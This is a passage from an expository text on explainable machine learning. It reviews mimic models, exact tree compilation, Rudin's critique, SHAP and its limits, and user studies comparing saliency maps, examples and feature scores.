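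Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, compared three local mimics on eight tabular datasets: a linear model, an ordinary decision tree and a neural decision tree. To build the neural tree, they fit an ordinary tree to the altered inputs, replace its hard thresholds with smooth ones and adjust all its parameters together. The target model was a network with four hidden layers. Four of the datasets show the range of results:

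| Dataset | Linear model | Ordinary tree | Neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Breast cancer | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Ames house prices | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

The neural tree fitted best on seven of the eight datasets, with Ames house prices the exception.

They also repeated the test on target networks with increasing numbers of hidden layers. With three or more, the linear model's R² often fell below 0.2. Ordinary trees fell behind at two or three layers, while neural trees continued to fit well. Linear models did better in the main comparison, with R² between 0.24 and 0.89 on the four-layer network. Still, a linear explanation of a deep network can miss most of the variation in its outputs, and a user who sees only the weights can't tell whether it does.

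The neural tree fits better than the linear model, but its explanations for handwritten digits were less consistent across repeated runs, with an average cosine similarity of 0.82 compared with 0.98 for the linear model. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that the neural tree is still interpretable because a person can trace a path from its root to a leaf. Their measures do not test whether people can do this, and smooth thresholds make the path harder to follow because an input no longer falls entirely on one side of a threshold.

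### Same outputs, different reasons

A mimic can match its target's outputs and still use different evidence. Bacha and George's network relied on a red square to recognise sheep. If every sheep photograph has a square, a mimic that detects wool can agree with such a network on all of them but give the wrong explanation. Testing on new photographs from the same source won't expose the problem, which only shows up in photographs that have the sheep or the square but not both.

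This possibility follows from what Breiman called the Rashomon effect. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes it as the fact that many models can predict almost equally well while relying on different features. This helps someone choosing a classifier, because one of those models may be simple. But it also means that similar predictions are weak evidence of similar reasons, which is a problem for someone explaining an existing classifier.

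Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) tested this in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, using networks that imitate people. The data were 1,367 AI-generated images that 25 people had rated for how authentic they looked. The researchers took six pretrained image networks, left their parameters unchanged and trained a small addition to each one to predict the ratings. They trained each addition ten times, with different random starting points and data splits. The predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.50 to 0.63.

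They then compared heatmaps of the evidence behind each prediction. Grad-CAM maps from repeated trainings of the same network were similar, with average correlations between 0.78 and 0.99. Maps from different networks agreed much less. When the researchers masked small patches and recorded the change in the prediction, the average correlation between different networks was near zero, except between the closely related VGG16 and VGG19, where it was 0.35.

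The networks also relied on different kinds of information. VGG16 and another network, EfficientNetB3, predicted the authenticity ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.50. People tended to rate high-quality images as authentic, so the researchers statistically removed the influence of image quality. EfficientNetB3's predictions still had a correlation of 0.20 with the authenticity ratings, but VGG16's had only 0.01, so VGG16 had evidently learned to predict authenticity from image quality.

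None of these networks imitated people closely, so their different heatmaps may partly reflect different predictions. Heatmap methods also introduce errors. A mimic that agreed with its target on nearly every input could differ from it less, although the sheep example shows that it could still differ somewhat.

They combined 60 trained networks into an ensemble and fitted LIME's linear model to it, with an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7. Yet LIME's maps had correlations of only 0.5 to 0.6 with maps made by masking the ensemble's inputs.

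### Compiling an ensemble into one tree

For tree ensembles, a mimic can be exact. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) search for the smallest single tree that gives the same label as the ensemble for every possible input.

Suppose three trees vote on a loan. One approves if the applicant's income is above $30,000, another if it is above $50,000 and the last if savings are above $10,000. These thresholds divide applicants into six boxes, three income ranges by two savings ranges, and the vote is the same for everyone in a box. The smallest equivalent tree tests savings first. Applicants with more than $10,000 need an income above $30,000, and everyone else needs one above $50,000. This tree always gives the same result as the vote, using two tests per applicant instead of three votes.

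The algorithm computes the smallest possible depth Φ of a tree for a region R made up of such boxes:

Φ(R) = 0 if every box in R has the same label; otherwise Φ(R) = min over all cuts of [1 + max(Φ(R_left), Φ(R_right))]

It starts with the whole input space, splits it at the available thresholds and stores each result for reuse.

The number of boxes grows very quickly. Ten features with nine thresholds each produce ten billion boxes. Vidal and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, as is even checking whether a given tree matches an ensemble. This means no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Vidal and Ferry point out that modern solvers often handle such problems in practice. On six datasets with 7 to 17 features, finding the shallowest tree took 7 seconds on average, and finding the one with the fewest leaves took about 4 minutes. A faster version does not guarantee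 the smallest tree but still guarantees an exact match.

Size is the other cost. The ensembles in these experiments had ten trees of depth 3:

| Model | Average number of leaves |
|---|---|
| Original ensemble, all ten trees together | 51 |
| Exact tree with the smallest depth | 567 |
| Exact tree with the fewest leaves | 227 |
| Smallest-depth tree after pruning | 33 |

For the breast cancer data, the exact tree with the smallest depth had 2,279 leaves, too many to take in as a whole, although following one patient through it takes at most about 13 questions. Many of the branches cover inputs that never occur, such as a pregnant man. Vidal and colleagues therefore remove every split that has no training examples on one side. The pruned trees were almost as accurate as the ensembles (80.3% against 80.4% on average), but they are no longer guaranteed to behave identically.

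The method covers ensembles that vote, whereas boosted trees like those of Che and colleagues add up scores. Many neural networks also have an exact counterpart. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that a ReLU, a common type of unit, either outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged. For a given input, the units that output zero drop out, and the rest of the network reduces to a linear classifier that is exact for all inputs with the same pattern of zeros. But 20 such units can have up to about a million patterns, and for a photograph each linear classifier has a weight for every pixel.

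### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a separate explanation model must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the original model completely, people could use it instead. If it agrees 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who can't tell which explanations are wrong can't trust any of them. An analyst also has two models to debug instead of one.

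Rudin also argues that a mimic model may use different features from the original model even when their predictions agree almost perfectly. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so a model that uses only age and criminal history could produce the same pattern. Rudin proposes calling mimic models "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

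Ribeiro and colleagues had defended local mimics two years earlier. They accept that only a complete description of a model can be completely faithful, but argue that an explanation of one prediction needs to be faithful only near the input being explained. They also want to explain any classifier, including accurate ones that people can't interpret, so that people can compare classifiers and find flaws like the reliance on "Posting".

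The strength of this reply depends on the local fit, which is often modest for deep networks. Querying the target model does help with Rudin's 10%, because a designer can run both models on the same input and withhold the explanation if they disagree. It can also help with correlated features. ProPublica's model described existing defendants, whose race, age and criminal history were correlated. If race is one of the target model's inputs, a designer can change it while keeping the other inputs fixed, and if the output never changes, the model does not use race directly. However, the altered inputs may be unrealistic, and outsiders can't run this test if they can't query the model.

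The exact trees show a gap in Rudin's argument. A perfectly faithful explanation does make the original model unnecessary, but it can still be hard to understand, as a tree with 2,279 leaves is.

For high-stakes decisions, Rudin would allow a black box only if its deployer can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), such a rule would probably mean that black boxes were rarely or never used for these decisions. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, based on age and the number of past crimes, predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS. Frosst and Hinton's approach also avoids the objection, because they use the soft tree in place of the network, so its filters describe the model that makes the decision. The tree was less accurate than the network, by 2.5 percentage points on handwritten digits and 14.9 on the letters.

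## Explaining classifiers of tabular data

Every column in a table has a name, so an explanation can refer directly to "income" without first working out which pixels belong together. A condition on a column also takes only a few words to state, which makes rules easier to use than they are for images. Training examples are harder to use, because people have to read a row of 20 numbers one at a time, whereas they can recognise a photograph of a flagpole at a glance.

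### One loan applicant in three media

Suppose a bank's model estimates each applicant's risk of not repaying a loan, and the bank refuses anyone whose risk is above 0.5. The model uses only income and debt, although the bank's records also contain age. An invented applicant gets a risk of 0.9 and wants to know why. The bank could show two similar rows from its training data:

| | Income | Debt | Age | Repaid the loan |
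|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | $24,000 | $18,000 | 31 | unknown |
| Past applicant A | $25,000 | $17,000 | 58 | no |
| Past applicant B | $27,000 | $6,000 | 33 | yes |

A and B differ in both debt and age, and the rows don't show that the model ignores age. Which row counts as more similar also depends on how the program measures distance. A is much closer to the applicant than B in raw numbers, but B is closer if one year of age counts as much as $1,000.

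The bank could instead give a rule, such as "If income is below $30,000 and debt is above $10,000, the risk is high." This rule contains exact limits and covers many applicants. But the applicant can't conclude that paying off $9,000 of debt would be enough, because a different rule might then apply and also lead to a refusal. *XALIGN* (2026) describes rules as more intuitive than other explanations of tabular models, but notes that rules with many conditions are hard to read.

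Feature scores give one number per column, here 0.5 for income and 0.2 for debt. They are quick to read and suggest that income mattered more, but they don't show the income or debt levels at which the risk changes.

### Shapley values and SHAP

These two scores are Shapley values, which cooperative game theory uses to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In an explanation, the players are columns, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the widely used SHAP method on this idea in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

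v(S) is the model's expected output when only the columns in the set S are known. In this example, v for the applicant is 0.2 with no column known, 0.6 with income, 0.3 with debt and 0.9 with both. The contribution of income depends on the order in which the columns become known. Income raises the output by 0.4 (from 0.2 to 0.6) if it comes first and by 0.6 (from 0.3 to 0.9) if it comes second. Its Shapley value is the average over both orders, 0.5. Debt contributes 0.1 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.2. The two values add up to 0.7, the whole change from 0.2 to 0.9.

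For a set F of d columns, the score of column i is

φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ F∖{i}} [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of columns other than i, and |S| is the number of columns in S. The fraction is the share of all column orderings in which exactly the columns in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only additive scores that meet three conditions. The scores and the starting value must sum to the model's output, and a missing feature must get a score of zero. If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination of features, that feature's score must not fall. LIME's weights generally violate the first or third condition.

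The exact formula needs the value of v for every possible set of columns. There are 32 sets for five columns and almost 17 million for 24. Kernel SHAP therefore tests a sample of sets and fits a linear model to the results, as LIME does, but gives each set the weight

π(S) = (d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|)]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. With five columns, a set of one or four columns has a weight of 0.2 and a set of two or three has a weight of 0.067. With these weights, a fit to all the sets gives exactly the Shapley values. For ensembles of decision trees, a faster method called TreeSHAP computes exact values without going through every set.

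### What it means not to know a column

Most models can't process a row with a missing value, so to compute v with debt unknown, a program fills in debts from other applicants and averages the model's outputs. It can draw these debts from all applicants, or only from those whose values in the known columns are similar to this applicant's.

When columns are correlated, their scores can depend on whether the program draws replacement values from all applicants or only from similar ones. Suppose half of all applicants have a low income and a low rent, and the other half have a high income and a high rent. A model ignores rent and gives a risk of 1 for low incomes and 0 for high ones, so its average output is 0.5. For an applicant with a low income, drawing from everyone gives income a score of 0.5 and rent a score of 0. Drawing only from similar applicants gives each column 0.25, because a low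 rent implies a low income. Drawing from everyone correctly shows that the model ignores rent, but it requires testing applicants with a low income and a high rent, who don't exist. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that the two approaches can give contradictory explanations in credit scoring, where age and account balance are often correlated, and recommends drawing from everyone by default.

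*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of an explanation that differed in how they handled unknown columns. The 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, judged whether cases were risky in 3,735 reviews. None of the versions made their decisions reliably more accurate than showing no explanation, but three raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 49% to 58%. The version participants found clearest drew each unknown column separately from all cases, and the one they found most confusing replaced unknown values with zero. Confidence was lower when scores were concentrated on a few columns, although designers often assume that such scores are easier to use.

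### What the scores leave out

Like superpixel scores, Shapley values don't show how features interact. In the loan example, income adds 0.4 by itself and 0.6 once debt is known. Each feature's score would be unchanged if income always added 0.5 and debt always added 0.2.

The scores also don't show what would happen if a value changed. With a single column, the Shapley value is the model's output minus its average output, whether the output is rising or falling at that point. A column can also score zero even if the model uses it. In a linear model with independent columns, the score is the column's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average, so an applicant with average debt gets a score of zero for debt even if every additional dollar would raise the risk.

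*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this result. For any score a column might receive and any way the output might respond to small changes in that column, a moderately flexible class of models, such as neural networks, contains a model with both. Someone who knows only the score therefore isn't guaranteed to do better than random guessing at telling whether a higher income would raise or lower the risk. The theorem also covers integrated gradients.

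A guarantee concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on real data and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted the direction of the change in the model's output at close to chance level. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables. The researchers recommend running the model on the changed inputs instead of inferring the effect from scores.

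In additive models, which sum a separate effect for each column, each score depends only on its own column, so plotting the scores against the column's values shows exactly how the prediction would change. For other models, such a plot can mislead. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) give the example of a doctor who uses a model to predict heart disease. In one case, the scores for age seemed to rise with age among similar patients, yet raising one patient's age lowered that patient's predicted risk because the scores of other columns changed too. They propose varying the age of each of the 50 most similar patients and plotting the smallest and largest changes in the prediction. If the band between them is wide, the doctor should not use the plot to predict the effect of age.

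A bank can answer the applicant's "what if" question with a counterfactual, a similar row that the model would approve. Günther and colleagues imagine an applicant with $4,000 in her account who learns that $14,000 would be enough. She may assume that more than $14,000 would also be enough, and that the offer will still hold when she is two years older, but both assumptions can be false for a complicated model. The researchers therefore add a card that lists the conditions under which the advice holds. On the card for a decision tree trained on German credit data, the advice to an applicant without savings is to save 100 Deutschmarks, which works only as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account.

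Clear scores may even encourage unwarranted conclusions. In an online study of 200 people, *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) found that participants understood feature importance well but also inferred things it did not convey. They tended to be overconfident in these mistaken inferences.

### How people use signed and unsigned scores

*CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) studied how people reason when they use scores to predict a model's label. One group of participants saw only the attributes of each case, without an explanation. A second group saw signed attribution, with coloured bars showing how strongly each attribute pushed towards one label or the other. A third group saw unsigned importance, which kept only the bars that supported the model's label and did not show which label that was.

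The researchers first asked 20 university students to think aloud while making predictions. Each student saw two of the three conditions. They used four main strategies:

- Without an explanation, students picked a few attributes that seemed to separate the labels and ignored the rest.
- With unsigned importance, some looked at the most important attributes in the current case and tried to remember earlier cases with similar values.
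- Others added up the scores. With signed attribution everyone did this, but with unsigned importance they first had to guess each attribute's direction from earlier cases.
- A few looked for patterns in the importance bars alone. One student guessed "type 1" whenever a wine's vinegar taint was more important than its alcohol. This ignores the attributes' values, so it misses much of what determines the label.

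Some students found the importance scores confusing and went back to ignoring them.

In the main study, 335 people completed the task online, after the researchers had excluded another 165 who failed comprehension questions. Each participant worked with one of three datasets, on wine quality, forest types or people's incomes, and saw five attributes per case. In each of two sessions, participants practised on ten cases with feedback, then predicted labels in 36 test trials. Those who had trained with scores saw them in half of these trials. The table shows how often people predicted the model's label correctly, where guessing would give about 50%:

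| Condition | Income | Forest | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed attribution, visible in the test | 86% | 95% | 84% |
| Signed attribution, hidden in the test | 80% | 57% | 67% |
| Unsigned importance, visible in the test | 80% | 62% | 65% |
| Unsigned importance, hidden in the test | 74% | 59% | 69% |
| No explanation | 68% | 58% | 61% |

Visible signed attribution was significantly better than no explanation on all three datasets. However, signed bars nearly reveal the answer, because people can add them up and choose the label with the larger total. On the forest data, user fidelity fell from 95% to 57% when the bars were removed, about the same as for people who never saw an explanation. These participants had learned to read the bars but apparently hadn't learned how the model classifies the forest data.

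Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that training with scores also improved people's later predictions made without scores. Their separate tests for each dataset support this only weakly. Of the six comparisons between people who had trained with scores and people who had not, only the one for unsigned importance on the wine dataset was significant.

The forest scores came from SHAP and the others from LIME, and the wine model was a neural network while the other two were boosted trees. The study therefore can't show whether the large gap on the forest data came from the subject, the explanation method or the type of model.

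### A reader who remembers earlier cases

CoAX is also the name of the researchers' computable model of the reader, which could serve as a learner model in Bayesian Teaching. It assumes that people predict a label by recalling similar cases. The similarity between the current case x and a remembered case x′ is

S(x, x′) = exp(−α d(x, x′) + A), where A = −λ ln Δt

Here d is the distance between the two cases, and α sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. A is the strength of the memory, which fades with the time Δt since the person saw x′. The researchers fixed λ, the rate of fading, at 0.5. The simulated reader recalls only cases whose A is above a threshold. The probability of a label is the total similarity of the recalled cases with that label, divided by the total similarity of all recalled cases.

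Suppose a reader remembers two loan applicants and α is 10. The high-risk one is at a distance of 0.1 and appeared four time steps ago, so its similarity is e⁻¹ × 4^(−1/2) = 0.18. The low-risk one is at a distance of 0.3 and appeared one step ago, so its similarity is e⁻³ = 0.05. The reader predicts "high risk" with a probability of 0.79 because the high-risk applicant is a much closer match, even though it appeared earlier.

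Each strategy uses memory differently. A reader who focuses on the most important attributes computes d from those attributes alone. A reader who adds up scores predicts label 1 with probability

P(label 1) = σ(ζ Σ_r a_r y_r)

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), a_r is the size of attribute r's score, and y_r is +1 if the attribute points to label 1 and −1 if it points to the other label. The number ζ sets how strongly the total affects the answer. For the loan applicant, with scores of 0.5 and 0.2 and ζ = 3, the reader predicts "high risk" with a probability of 0.89. If the scores are unsigned and the reader wrongly guesses that debt lowers the risk, the probability drops to 0.71.

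For each session, the researchers chose the strategy and parameters that best matched the participant's answers. They compared this fit with three ordinary machine-learning models: a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour model and a small neural network. Lower is better for both measures in the table. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is low when a model gives high probabilities to the participant's actual answers. A coin flip would score 0.69. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds a penalty for adjustable parameters.

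| Explanation | NLL, CoAX | NLL, best alternative | BIC, CoAX | BIC, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.58 | 26.0 | 26.7 |
| Unsigned importance | 0.38 | 0.59 | 25.8 | 27.0 |
| Signed attribution | 0.31 | 0.43 | 25.7 | 21.3 |

CoAX has the better NLL in every condition, but for signed attribution it is no longer better once the penalty is applied. Choosing among several strategies after seeing a participant's answers also makes a good fit easier, so a test on new answers would be more convincing. Across conditions, the average accuracy of simulated participants correlated at 0.99 with that of real people. Accuracies can correlate despite a steady gap, though, and on the income data the simulated participants scored 3 to 8 percentage points lower than real people.

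The strategies that best fit participants' predictions may explain why unsigned importance helped less. When these scores were visible, ignoring them was the best fit for 22% to 35% of sessions, and adding them up, which led to the most accurate predictions, was the best fit for 37% to 39%. The researchers excluded the roughly 14% of participants whose predictions best fit random guessing from this analysis.

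### Simulated readers with more attributes

Bin Rawshan and colleagues then used CoAX to explore conditions they had not tested on people. They simulated 100 participants per condition and varied the number of attributes from one to nine. Without an explanation, the simulated participants became less accurate as the number of attributes grew. Unsigned importance reduced this loss, and accuracy rose when the explanation was signed attribution.

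The researchers present these results as hypotheses for future studies. The simulated readers used strategies and parameters taken from people who saw five attributes, and real people who see nine bars may skip some or change their strategy. The result for signed attribution is therefore not yet evidence that people can cope with longer lists of scores.

### Choosing columns that people understand

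A column's name helps only if people know what it means. In *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) contrast two reasons for refusing a loan, low "income" and low "character". Most people understand the first, but the second is ambiguous. The researchers developed a questionnaire on how well people think they understand a column, and tested it on 1,440 participants. It has eight questions for numerical columns and nine for categorical ones, covering the column's meaning and its relevance to the prediction. One sample item concerns an applicant refused because of a credit score of 56.95. Someone may know what a credit score is but not know whether 56.95 is high.

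In a later study, the same team used this questionnaire to help decide which columns a model should use. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, worked with one dataset on customers who leave a telephone company and one on the medical signs of smoking. They proceeded as follows:

1. They collected about 30 ratings per column and averaged them.
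2. They ranked the columns by how much they helped a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, to predict the label. They kept the top nine for the telephone data and the top eight for the medical data.
3. From these, they selected the five that people understood best. For comparison, they also selected the five most informative columns, regardless of the ratings.
4. They trained a new random forest on each set of five and turned its SHAP scores into sentences.

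On the medical data, this procedure replaced serum creatinine and the liver enzyme GTP with age and weight. On a five-point scale, the average rating of the selected columns rose from 3.54 to 3.79 for the medical data and from 3.96 to 4.16 for the telephone data. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two labels, stayed between 75% and 76% in all four cases. But a forest with all 24 medical columns had reached 83%, so limiting the model to five columns seems to have lowered accuracy whichever five the researchers chose.

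Fifty-nine people rated the explanations one at a time, and their ratings of the two kinds did not differ significantly. Another 60 people saw the explanations in pairs and chose the one they understood better. They preferred the explanation with more understandable columns an estimated 64.5% of the time on the telephone data and 71.5% on the medical data, where 50% would mean no preference. Neither experiment tested whether people could predict the model's output more accurately with these explanations.

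Like splitting prototypes, this approach changes the target model, so it can't explain an existing one. Keeping the obscure columns in the model and omitting them only from the explanation would make the explanation easier to read, but if the existing model relies on creatinine, an explanation that mentions only age and weight leaves out part of the reason for the model's output.

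## Experiments that compare the media

Most user studies compare a single medium against no explanation. Testing several media in one experiment is a fairer way to compare them, because all participants work with the same classifier and similar cases. Participants usually either predict the classifier's label, a task called forward simulation, or see the label and decide whether to accept it. In both tasks, an explanation can help people notice errors but also make them doubt correct labels, so an overall average can hide these opposite effects.

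### Fifteen versions of the barn experiment

In the barn experiment, Yang and colleagues tested 631 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person predicted ResNet-50's label for 150 pictures, choosing between two options. The conditions differed in three ways:

- The two options had real names, such as "flagpole" and "barn", or just the names "Category A" and "Category B".
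- Participants saw no examples, four helpful ones, or four whose helpfulness varied from trial to trial.
- They saw no saliency maps, maps in the form of a coloured overlay, or maps that blurred the unimportant parts of each picture.

This makes 18 combinations. The researchers left out the three with neither real names nor examples, because people could only have guessed, and assigned each participant to one of the other 15. The instructions warned that the robot sometimes made mistakes, but participants got no feedback on their predictions.

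The main comparison is between people who saw no explanation and people who saw both maps and helpful examples. Both groups saw the real names. The table shows how often they predicted the network's label correctly:

| Pictures | No explanation (76 people) | Maps and helpful examples (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| The 50 that the network got right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| The 100 that the network got wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |

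The explanations raised user fidelity by about five percentage points. Participants predicted more of the network's errors but fewer of its correct labels. Even with a full explanation, they predicted the errors less accurately than a coin flip. Results varied more among participants who saw explanations, so some probably benefited much more than others.

### A classifier that is usually right

The overall gain depends on the choice of pictures, because the network was wrong on two thirds of them. A simple calculation, which Yang and colleagues did not make, gives the result for other error rates. Suppose the network is right on a share p of the pictures and the rates in the table stay the same. The explained group's lead, in percentage points, is then

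11.4 × (1 − p) − 6.4 × p

The two groups would do equally well overall if the network were right about 64% of the time (p = 0.64), and the group with explanations would do worse if the network were right more often. If the network were right 90% of the time, people would predict its label correctly in 75.4% of cases with explanations and 80.0% without.

The 64% break-even point is a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the explained group's 78.9% runs from 71.6% to 84.8%, which alone could put the break-even point anywhere from about 46% to 96%. The rates might also change if people encountered fewer errors.

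Some mistakes are also more harmful than others. With a network that is right 90% of the time, the explanations would still be worthwhile if overlooking an error were more than about five times as harmful as doubting a correct label.

### Separate effects of maps and examples

Yang and colleagues separated the effects of maps and examples by comparing all the conditions that included each medium with all those that didn't. Maps raised the odds of a correct prediction by about 54% when the network was wrong and lowered them by about 43% when it was right. The choice between colour and blur for the maps made no significant difference.

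Showing examples had no significant effect on its own, whether the network was right or wrong. When the network was right, however, helpful sets more than doubled the odds of a correct prediction compared with the sets of varying helpfulness; the difference was small and not significant when it was wrong. The learner model's score for a set of examples also predicted people's answers only when the network was right. Bayesian Teaching could therefore find examples that supported a correct label, but the examples that led the learner model to "flagpole" did not reliably lead people to that label.

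Many of the comparison sets pointed the learner model to the wrong answer, so doing better than these sets does not show that helpful examples are better than no examples.

In a second experiment, people chose between sets of examples. They slightly preferred helpful sets to random ones and clearly preferred them to misleading ones. The preference was strongest when the categories were unfamiliar.

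### Familiarity and belief projection

If people project their own beliefs onto the network, they should do so most confidently when the picture is easy for them. To test this, Yang and colleagues asked seven other people whether they could match images from each pair of categories to the right names. Participants in the main experiment predicted the network's correct labels more often for familiar pairs than for unfamiliar ones, but predicted its errors less often.

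Maps and examples both weakened the two effects of familiarity. Maps therefore helped most when the network was wrong about something people knew well, as with the barn, because a person has to know which part of a picture matters to see that the network is using the wrong part. When the network was right, examples improved predictions for unfamiliar pairs and worsened them for familiar ones. Four photographs can teach someone to tell two breeds of terrier apart, but they add little when the person already knows what the object looks like, as with a barn.

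These results fit belief projection, but they don't rule out a general belief that computers are accurate. To separate the two explanations, researchers need cases in which people's own answers are wrong.

### Medical experts and their own diagnoses

X-rays offer such cases, because even trained readers make mistakes. Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, tested seven radiology residents and one medical student. The classifier, AlbuNet, looked for pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. In each of eight trials, participants followed these steps:

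1. They gave their own diagnosis on a scale from 0 (certainly absent) to 100 (certainly present).
2. They saw four example X-rays with saliency maps. AlbuNet had correctly found a pneumothorax in one, correctly found none in another, and made one mistake of each kind in the other two.
3. They saw AlbuNet's saliency map for the X-ray in question and predicted its answer on the same scale.

When AlbuNet had found a pneumothorax, participants' predictions rose by 3.7 points for every 10-point increase in their own diagnosis, but the two were unrelated when it had not found one. This is at best partial support for belief projection, and it comes from only 64 predictions. All participants also saw explanations, which may have reduced any projection.

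Participants predicted AlbuNet's answer correctly in six of the eight trials on average, where guessing would give four. The experiment had no control group without explanations, so it is unclear how much the explanations contributed. The maps also nearly revealed the answer, because they showed the probability of pneumothorax that AlbuNet assigned to each pixel, and AlbuNet's overall answer depended on how many pixels had a high probability.

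In 16 further trials, participants saw AlbuNet's answer and decided whether they would certify the model for similar X-rays. They certified it in 46 of the 64 cases where it was right and 25 of the 64 where it was wrong. Adding examples to the maps made no reliable difference. In 16 of the 25 mistaken certifications, participants said one reason was that they agreed with the diagnosis, so they had probably misread the X-ray.

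### Photographs that fool the network

Natural adversarial images are unaltered photographs that people recognise easily but a network confidently mislabels. *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021) used them to compare saliency maps with examples. The study divided 160 people equally into four groups, which saw no explanation, maps only, examples only, or both. The 89 pictures were split almost equally among ordinary pictures that ResNet-50 labelled correctly, ordinary pictures it mislabelled, and natural adversarial images, such as an accordion it labelled "breastplate".

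Converting the coefficients of their regression into probabilities, for a typical participant and label, gives these estimates of user fidelity:

| Explanation | Network right | Ordinary error | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 27% | 26% |
| Maps | 95% | 44% | 49% |
| Examples | 88% | 32% | 35% |
| Both | 88% | 39% | 47% |

Maps helped people predict errors more than examples did. Folke and colleagues report that maps helped about four times as much as examples on adversarial images, but their coefficients (1.01 for maps and 0.46 for examples) suggest about twice as much. They think maps help with these images because they reveal the strange features the network tends to focus on. Adding examples to maps did not help further and, if anything, made people's predictions slightly worse.

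All the explanations lowered user fidelity when the network was right, and examples lowered it more than maps did. In the barn experiment, helpful examples improved predictions of correct labels, but only compared with less helpful sets. Here the comparison is with no examples, and people without explanations were already almost perfect on these pictures, so helpful examples could improve predictions only slightly but could make them much worse.

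### Judging a label instead of predicting it

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) found the opposite ranking of maps and examples in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*. They showed 320 lay participants pictures, each with a network's label and its confidence, and asked whether the label was right. About half the participants saw ImageNet photographs, and the rest saw photographs of 120 dog breeds. The network had labelled a third of the pictures correctly and made ordinary errors on another third. The researchers had slightly altered the remaining third to cause errors.

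One group saw only the label and the confidence score. Each of the other groups also saw one kind of explanation:

| Explanation | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score alone | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

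The neighbours were the three training images of the predicted class closest to the picture in the network's feature space. On ImageNet, participants shown neighbours did significantly better than those shown Grad-CAM maps. The map that ignores the classifier came from a separate program that marks whatever object stands out. Participants did about as well with this map as with Grad-CAM, so Grad-CAM's information about the classifier was of little use for this task.

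Neighbours can reveal an error when the two classes look different. In one case, the network labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet", and the image's neighbours were birds with a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. A heatmap often marks only the main object, whether the label is right or wrong. Neighbours are less helpful when the network confuses two similar dog breeds, because they look almost identical to the dog in the picture. On dog images, both neighbours and extremal perturbation were significantly worse than the confidence score alone.

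Before every question, all participants read a definition of the predicted label and saw three random training images that the network had correctly given that label with high confidence. The results therefore show what similar images add to these typical ones, not the effect of showing examples at all.

The harm on dogs also depends on how often the network is wrong. Participants shown neighbours accepted more labels, including wrong ones, which lowers accuracy when two thirds of the labels are wrong. To estimate the results for a realistic mix, Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered pictures and weighted the others by how often each kind occurs in the full dataset. Neighbours then gave the highest accuracy on dogs, 82.9%, slightly above the 81.1% from automatically accepting every label with a confidence of at least 0.5.

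The researchers repeated the ImageNet task with 11 experts in machine learning. The six who saw neighbours were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the five who saw Grad-CAM. Lay participants had also done better with neighbours, but the expert groups are too small to give a reliable estimate of the size of the difference.

### Feature scores and examples for house prices

With tables, the main comparison is between examples and feature scores. Adhikari, Tax and colleagues (2018), in *LEAFAGE*, derived both from the same local mimic model, a linear one. The size of each weight, multiplied by the feature's value, gives the feature's importance. The weights w also determine which training houses count as similar to the house z:

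b(t) = |w·t − w·z| × ‖t − z‖

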